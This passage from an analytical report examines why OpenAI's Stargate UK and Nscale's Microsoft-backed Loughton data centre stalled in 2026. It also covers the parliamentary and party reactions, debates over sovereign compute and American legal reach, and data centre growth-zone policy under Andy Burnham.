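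On 25 September, Nscale closed a $3.36 billion funding round ahead of the listing, slightly less than the $3.5 billion it wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*). It hoped to raise up to $3 billion more by selling shares to the public, possibly in October.

Nscale's direct financial loss from Loughton was probably small. Its October 2025 contract with Microsoft covered 200,000 GPUs for $24 billion, or $120,000 each. At that rate, the Loughton agreement would have been worth about $2.8 billion, less than 3% of the $103 billion of contracts that Nscale reported in September. By November the total had risen to $105.8 billion, so if the September figure included Loughton, new business more than replaced it.

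The damage to investors' confidence may have been greater. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contracts, so the company has to show that it can deliver what they ordered. Nscale was also late in Norway, where Dina reported that its flagship site was six months behind schedule, with 6.4 MW running of a planned 30 MW. According to Wheatley, the problems there included leaks in the cooling system, regulatory hurdles and a fire.

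Nscale's shares do not appear to have started trading by early December. Wheatley called the Loughton news a "massive setback" for the listing, but investors had also turned against similar companies. Shares in CoreWeave, the best known of them, fell 25% in the week before Microsoft's exit became public, and the Australian company Firmus gave up its listing for lack of support. Nscale might have had to delay the listing even if Microsoft had stayed.

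### Loughton, Stargate UK and Sines

Nscale also supplies Microsoft at Sines in Portugal. According to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*, it has agreed to install more than 66,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs there. That is more than it had advertised for the whole of Britain. Under the agreement, Nscale will invest an extra €695 million in shared infrastructure and a second building of 200 MW. In October 2026 the project still seemed to be on track.

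| | Loughton | Stargate UK | Sines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Microsoft | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| GPUs | 23,040 | Up to 8,000, possibly 31,000 later | More than 66,000 |
| What the customer agreed to | A commitment to the site | To explore renting | A supply agreement |
| Main known obstacle | No grid power until the 2030s | Energy costs and regulation, according to OpenAI | None that has stopped it |
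| Position in late 2026 | No announced customer | Dormant | Apparently going ahead |

Microsoft's decision to sign for Loughton is some of the best evidence that British electricity prices do not rule out an AI data centre. It committed to the site on the day OpenAI promised to explore renting, with the same developer and under the same copyright law, and stayed for thirteen months. However, Microsoft already sells Azure to businesses throughout Britain, some of which want their data kept in the country, so it could expect to fill Loughton with paying customers. OpenAI had announced no such customers, so electricity prices may have mattered more to it.

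The two British projects also needed different help from the government. Loughton lacked a grid connection, so cheaper electricity would not have saved it. A faster connection might not have saved Stargate UK, because OpenAI complained about the cost of energy, not the wait for it. The full version of Stargate UK would have outgrown Cobalt Park's existing data centres and could have run into the same connection problem, but OpenAI paused the project long before it reached that size.

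The dates only partly support the idea that Loughton's problems put OpenAI off. News of the grid delay came in July, three months after the pause, although Nscale may have known earlier and could have told its other customers. The scaffolding story appeared a month before the pause, when OpenAI was supposed to be deciding whether to rent from Nscale, and is unlikely to have helped. Neither company has said that it played any role.

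The Sines project in Portugal had the same developer and customer as Loughton, but it continued while Loughton failed. This suggests that the site was a problem and makes it harder to blame Nscale alone. The comparison is less useful for explaining why OpenAI stayed away from Britain, because Sines has newer chips, a different customer from Stargate UK and cheaper electricity for businesses than Britain, and any of these could explain the difference.

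## The political response in Britain and the dispute over sovereign compute

Opposition politicians blamed the government for the pause, and the government replied with investment figures that had little to do with Stargate UK. Few politicians on either side asked what Britain would have gained from the project. OpenAI had offered it as a way to keep sensitive work under British jurisdiction, but the models and chips would have been American. Britain would have controlled the building and had some control over the data, but almost no control over whether OpenAI kept the service running.

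### Party reactions in April 2026

Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow science minister, accepted OpenAI's explanation. When global firms cite energy costs and regulation as reasons to walk away, he said, "it tells you everything about the direction of travel". He also accused Labour of chasing headlines about big technology companies while neglecting British start-ups and the conditions that attract investment, The Independent reported. His point about energy is awkward for his own party, which governed until July 2024, because Britain had the highest industrial electricity price of any reporting IEA member that year.

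Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat science spokesperson, called the pause a "wake-up call" and urged ministers to deal with energy prices and gaps in infrastructure. The Labour MP Clive Lewis accused his own party's government of putting announcements before delivery and saw this as a sign of deeper weaknesses in its industrial strategy, according to Computing.

Lewis's complaint is the best supported of the three because it can be checked against the documents of September 2025. Ministers celebrated Stargate UK when OpenAI had agreed only to explore renting chips. Spencer and Collins relied on OpenAI's own account of why it paused the project.

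A government spokesperson responded with figures for the whole AI sector, including more than £100 billion of private investment, which the technology department had also used in March to defend Loughton. OpenAI had pledged none of that money, so the figures did not explain what had happened to its project. The department said little about the pause itself, but Mobile World Live's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on hold* (2026) reports it as saying that Stargate UK remained a key element of a wider push for computing capacity.

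### What ministers told the select committees

Two select committees, which are groups of MPs who question ministers and other witnesses, discussed data centres on 8 July. Five days earlier, the Guardian had reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before the announcement. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, that some data centres "have not seen the investment that has been promised" and had struggled to connect to the grid. She asked whether Kendall was confident that the money would come. "Yes, I am", Kendall replied, according to the committee's transcript, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Kendall then described the £5 million for each growth zone and the local taskforces. Neither obliges a company to build anything, and Microsoft left Loughton three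 months after the hearing.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a larger claim the same day. He told the July session of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) that one of his first acts in the job had been to negotiate for 100,000 GPUs to come to Britain, the largest deployment in Europe. He was probably referring to much the same chips as Nvidia, which had spoken in September 2025 of up to 120,000. Nscale had advertised about 54,000 of those for Microsoft and OpenAI, as much as 45% of Nvidia's total. OpenAI had already paused its project when Narayan spoke, and by late October neither the chips meant for Microsoft nor those meant for OpenAI had a customer.

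Narayan also told MPs that "almost none" of the money in the growth zones was public, and that planning help and similar support had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment. This is a fair defence against the charge of wasting taxpayers' money, but it also explains why ministers could do so little in April, since the government had not paid for the project and so had no contract to enforce.

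In February, the Business and Trade Committee had asked whether the suspended technology deal with Washington put investment at risk. Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave both told MPs they would carry on regardless. "The infrastructure we build in the UK is not on wheels", said Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, in the committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). He was right about finished data centres, but Microsoft could still leave the Loughton project because the site was only a scaffolding yard.

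### The response in the North East

North East leaders seem to have said much less in public about the pause than politicians in Westminster, probably in part because they had little to do with the project. IT之家's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's July investigation, reports that official records show no meeting between OpenAI or Nscale and the authorities in North Tyneside, where Cobalt Park is. Nvidia met the North East Combined Authority only in February 2026, five months after the announcement. Nscale said that its chief commercial officer had travelled to North Tyneside, but did not say whether the officer had met any officials there.

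The lack of meetings matters little for the first phase, which could have used existing data centres. But the larger second phase would almost certainly have needed planning permission, and developers usually talk to a council long before they apply.

More seriously, the Guardian's sources alleged that the government had hurriedly approached Nscale and OpenAI shortly before Donald Trump's visit and pressed them to agree on a project at Cobalt Park. One said ministers urgently needed something big to announce. Another said the government had practically forced Nscale to take part, that the project never had a chance, and that Sam Altman ended up with the blame.

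These sources are anonymous, and anyone close to Nscale or OpenAI would have good reason to blame ministers. But their account fits what the parties published: a promise only to explore, an unrealistic date, and a site that apparently nobody from OpenAI had seen. If the account is even roughly right, the criticism from Lewis and Spencer was too mild, because they accused the government of overselling a deal, while the sources say it asked for the deal in order to have something to promote.

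### What a British location would have secured

There is no agreed definition of sovereignty in the dispute. *Computing* describes sovereign compute as systems that allow sensitive data to be processed within national borders, a definition Stargate UK would have met easily. In a parliamentary debate on 10 March 2026, one speaker objected to an even looser definition from the House of Commons Library, under which digital sovereignty is an organisation's capacity to make informed choices about its digital future. The speaker said this would make choosing between Amazon and Microsoft for a data centre count as sovereignty, according to *Westminster Brief*.

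Narayan gave MPs a more demanding definition, under which a country is sovereign in AI if it has access to essential inputs and can shape the technology according to its own values. Stargate UK would have helped somewhat with access, since the chips would have been in Britain, but it would have done very little to help Britain shape the technology, because OpenAI decides how its models behave.

A data centre in Britain has some practical advantages. A hospital could run its records through a model without sending them abroad. British inspectors could visit the building. If a cable under the Atlantic failed, the service might keep working, provided it did not depend on OpenAI's systems in America. If OpenAI left, the chips would stay in place and Nscale could rent them to another customer.

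The location would have given much less protection from American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data from technology companies within their jurisdiction, wherever the companies store it. They need a warrant or a similar order, which the company can challenge in court. OpenAI is an American company, so it would probably have had to hand over any British data it could read. Nscale is British, but it has American operations and has filed to list its shares in New York, so American courts might have jurisdiction over it too.

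Sanctions are a second route. When the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, he lost his Microsoft email account. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled it, but Milward told the February hearing that the court had made that decision in response to the sanction. The MP Martin Wrigley disputed this, arguing that Microsoft had had no choice. In either case, an American order stopped a European institution from giving one of its own officials an American service, regardless of where the servers were.

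A third route is export control, the power to stop companies from supplying sensitive technology abroad. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used this power to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A week later Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, told Narayan that the United States had delayed Britain's access to advanced models "in recent weeks", very likely referring to the same episode. Even with a data centre on Tyneside, Britain would have had to wait, because the order applied to the company that owned the models.

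| Risk to a British customer | Would computers in Britain help? |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data passing through other countries | Yes, if OpenAI did all the processing in Britain |
| An American court order for the data | Very little, because OpenAI would still control the service |
| American sanctions on the customer | No |
| American export controls on a new model | Very little |
| A broken link across the Atlantic | Partly, if the service could run on its own |
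| A worldwide shortage of chips | Partly, though OpenAI would decide who used them |
| OpenAI raising its price or ending the service | No |

Suppliers can reduce some of these risks. Milward said that Microsoft lets customers add their own encryption, sells a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time, and has promised in its contracts to defend government customers in American courts. Encryption protects stored files better than chatbot requests, because the computer normally has to decrypt a request before the model can process it. The promise to go to court has some value, but it leaves unclear what would happen to a customer such as a hospital if Microsoft lost.

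Milward recommended more British infrastructure to reduce dependence on data centres in Virginia, but then told the MPs that data in the cloud is equally secure wherever it is, and rejected the idea that "being on British shores is safer". The two statements are compatible, since local computers protect against some failures and not others, but the second gives a bank or ministry much less reason to pay extra for British capacity.

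Byrne had asked how Britain could protect itself if Washington used its control over cloud services against the country. Milward saw little reason for Washington to do so, because technology is one of America's greatest exports and Britain is a long-standing ally. "They were threatening to invade Greenland", Byrne replied. He suggested that a White House that now relies on tariffs might one day suspend cloud services. Milward is probably right that a complete cut-off is unlikely, but the threat of one could still give Washington leverage in a dispute over taxes or online safety.

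### The arguments for and against American capacity

Narayan made the fullest case for letting American companies build. He described three steps in which Britain first gets enough of the chips it cannot make, then spreads its purchases over several suppliers, and finally makes its own products in a few areas where it is strong, such as chips designed for inference. He argued that without computers in the country, there will be no British AI companies in the health service or national security. He said he did not want Britain still to be building data centres with foreign chips "in three to five years' time".

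The first step of that ladder is sensible, but Stargate UK was a poor example of it. OpenAI wanted the chips to run its own models. A British start-up could have paid to use those models but could not have trained a competing one on the same machines. CoreWeave's British data centres are a much better example. The company's vice-president Ben Richardson told the February hearing that customers can build, train and run their own models there. CoreWeave's sites therefore do more for British companies that want to develop AI than OpenAI's would have, even though both companies are American.

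A second argument is that the country that uses a technology best gains more than the country that invents it. Milward made this case to MPs. It suits Microsoft, which sells the technology, but two independent witnesses who are critical of the big companies also want Britain to concentrate on adoption. The defence and security think tank RUSI added in *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* (2025) that the American money would let Britain stay relevant in AI without equivalent Chinese investment, and called that a success.

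RUSI was more worried about the terms. It asked how sovereign infrastructure can be if American companies fund, design, build and operate it, and what those companies had received in return. It noted that some of them had lobbied against British online safety law. As an example of the danger, it cited Elon Musk's boast that the Ukrainian front line would collapse if he switched off Starlink, his satellite internet service. Having Starlink terminals in Ukraine did not give the Ukrainian army control over the network.

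Washington suspended the technology deal during a dispute over the digital services tax and online safety rules, which gives some support to RUSI's worry about regulation. Stargate UK alone was probably too small to give anyone much leverage. But a government that has promised voters tens of billions of American investment is in a weaker position because it has more to lose from a quarrel.

Another objection is that much of the money goes to foreign companies. Byrne told Narayan that Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, had argued that growth zones mainly benefit American companies by giving them cheap electricity. Narayan said that 70% to 75% of the value of a data centre goes to the chips, which come from companies abroad. At that rate, £510 million to £550 million of the roughly £730 million for Stargate UK's first phase would have left the country almost immediately.

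Five days after the pause, two computer scientists gave MPs a more radical criticism, in the April session of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Neil Lawrence of Cambridge said that government policy focused too much on supply, meaning infrastructure and deals with the companies that provide it. These deals are easy to announce. He wanted ministers to start from demand, by asking what British citizens and small businesses need. For example, he said his university was helping planning officers in South Cambridgeshire build their own AI tools for about £20,000. Four months later, they heard a national announcement that Google would solve planning.

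An MP asked whether Britain had outsourced the development of AI models to private billionaires with no loyalty to the state. Dame Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, who co-wrote the government review that led to Britain's AI strategy, answered "Yes". Lawrence added that the companies "are not evil" but have different incentives from the public.

Lawrence and Hall both run or advise on projects of the kind they recommended, so they have an interest too. Even a planning tool that costs £20,000 to develop has to run on somebody's chips, and if it uses a model from OpenAI or Google, it depends on that company. But they did show that a country can get useful results from AI without first attracting a project like Stargate, which weakens the claim that the pause was a national setback.

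### Who would have bought the capacity

Some public bodies and banks might insist on British computers, but nobody had named a customer for Stargate UK, and the memorandum of July 2025 did not commit the government to buying anything.

The government could have changed this by becoming a customer. A long contract backed by the Treasury is about the best security a lender can have, and much better than one with OpenAI, which was losing billions. If ministers had agreed to pay for a quarter of the first phase, at about £45 million a year, Nscale would have found it easier to borrow and OpenAI would have carried less of the risk.

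There were good reasons not to do it. Public bodies normally have to let suppliers compete. Models also improve so quickly that a department could have ended up paying for OpenAI's when Anthropic's or Google's were better. The whole first phase would have cost about £180 million a year in chips and electricity, so the government's £500 million sovereign AI fund would have paid for less than three years of it and left nothing for British companies.

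By July 2026, Kendall had told the science committee that the department was looking again at how the government buys cloud services, to see whether more of the money could go to British firms. Such a change might help Nscale, but it would help OpenAI only if officials counted an American model in a British company's data centre as British.

### The British alternatives

Britain already has publicly funded AI supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, about two-thirds as many as the first phase of Stargate UK. The government spent £225 million on it and gives researchers time on it for free. Isambard-AI is more sovereign than Stargate UK would have been because a public body decides who uses it and which models run on it, though it still uses American chips.

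A research machine is not a full substitute, because scientists apply for time on it for particular projects. A hospital that needs an answer within two seconds at any hour needs a commercial service with spare capacity and staff on call. The government's plan to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 might create room for both. Lawrence was unimpressed by the target, which he said was only about three times what better processors would deliver anyway. His estimate seems reasonable, because if chips double in performance every two years, the same number of them will do nearly six times as much after five years, and a twentyfold increase is about three and a half times that.

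The closest commercial alternative is a project by BT, Nscale and Nvidia to install up to 14 MW of what they call sovereign AI capacity at three existing BT sites. At the 2.2 kilowatts per chip implied by Nscale's plans for Loughton, 14 MW would power roughly 6,400 GPUs, or four-fifths of the 8,000 that OpenAI had said it would explore. The Next Web dismissed the project as a fraction of what Stargate UK had promised, which is true of Stargate UK's full version. British companies would own and run the service, so an American order to OpenAI would not stop it, though an order to Nvidia could still cut off replacement chips.

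Even if Britain owned the computers, it would still have to choose which model to run on them. An open model, whose developer publishes the weights, would free a British operator from relying on OpenAI, since nobody can withdraw a file that the operator has already copied. Hall pointed out that many Chinese models are open and very efficient, but said that security rules would prevent her students from using them. She and Lawrence recommended small language models, which cost less to build and run. These are probably good enough for sorting planning applications, but probably not for the hardest national security work, where ministers would want the best model available.

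The government is funding British models and chips. Besides the £500 million fund, it has a £1.1 billion hardware plan, and in the summer of 2026 it announced £60 million for two groups of universities to develop AI models. Hall thought the £500 million could make a difference if it helped people build their own models. These sums are far smaller than the $122 billion OpenAI raised in one round, which is why Narayan told MPs that Britain was not trying to develop a leading language model with public money.

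Even the newer support for British research comes partly from American suppliers. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing power worth $50 million a year for five years to researchers at Oxford, Imperial College and University College London who study the safety of AI agents. The machines will be in British data centres. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that scientists who work mainly with one company's tools may produce safety tests that suit those tools (Koopman, 2026, *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*). He wanted the government to insist on open publication.

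### Data centre policy under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham's team was uneasy about Britain's reliance on American technology even before he replaced Keir Starmer in the summer of 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Byrne read to Narayan. As prime minister, Burnham has mostly changed who is in charge. A new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports directly to him, and a unit called No. 10 North has taken over policy on local growth, Dods Political Intelligence reports. Narayan was promoted, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Onwurah dated 4 September, addresses him as a minister who attends Cabinet and whose post is split between the Cabinet Office and a merged department for business, science and trade.

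Burnham wants to give regions more power, but AI policy has moved closer to his own office, which leaves the growth zones in an awkward position. Narayan had argued in July that there was no conflict, because mayors, councils and universities had developed the bids for the zones themselves.

On 9 September Ian Lavery asked Burnham to support a moratorium on new data centres until regulation caught up, and to introduce a levy on them. Lavery is the Labour MP whose constituency includes the growth zone's Cambois site, in the region that was supposed to gain most. Burnham answered, "At this point, I won't go as far as a moratorium" (Stan, 2026, *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed*). He said that communities should see the benefits and that data centres could attract other investment over time. The same day, the think tank Verdant estimated that planned data centres would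 create only about a quarter of the permanent jobs that the industry projects. The government and the trade body techUK rejected its method.

The strongest criticism of the policy since the pause came on 27 October from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption. It had sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 government bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Between July 2024 and June 2026, ministers and the most senior officials met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental organisations about the policy. The group calculates in *Zoned Out* that 84% of ministers' meetings on data centres with outside organisations were with businesses or their trade associations.

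Some imbalance is natural because companies, unlike environmental groups, build data centres. The figures also cover only ministers and the top two ranks of civil servants, so more junior officials may have met other people. The timing is harder to excuse, since ministers saw both community groups after deciding to make those areas growth zones. The government's working group on sustainability met once in 17 months. A government spokesperson replied that data centres should benefit the communities that host them and that ministers welcome the views of environmental groups.

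In response to the requests, the department also told the campaigners that the extra £20 billion for the North East zone was an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, according to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026). EuropeanPowell advised on the research.

Spotlight on Corruption also found that AI companies had hired 38 former ministers and senior civil servants. Onwurah's letter raised one such case, that of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. She called this a clear conflict of interest. On 12 November, Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) reported that lobbying contacts about AI with politicians in London and Edinburgh had multiplied since 2022, when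 there were 42. Much of that growth was bound to happen, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

Spotlight on Corruption called for a moratorium until the government sets strict rules for data centres. The Green Party used the findings to accuse Labour of being "charmed by corporate lobbyists" (Barber, 2026, *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’*). The government has not changed course. The Data Centre Covenant, which the Treasury published the day after the report came out, does not stop anyone from building data centres.

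Progress in the zones is uneven. In Lanarkshire, a £300 million financing package is paying to expand one data centre and build another, and the South Wales zone has its first announced commitment from a commercial customer. Kendall also promised MPs time to examine a national planning policy for data centres and the results of a public consultation on it. The government chose all five growth zones before holding such a consultation.
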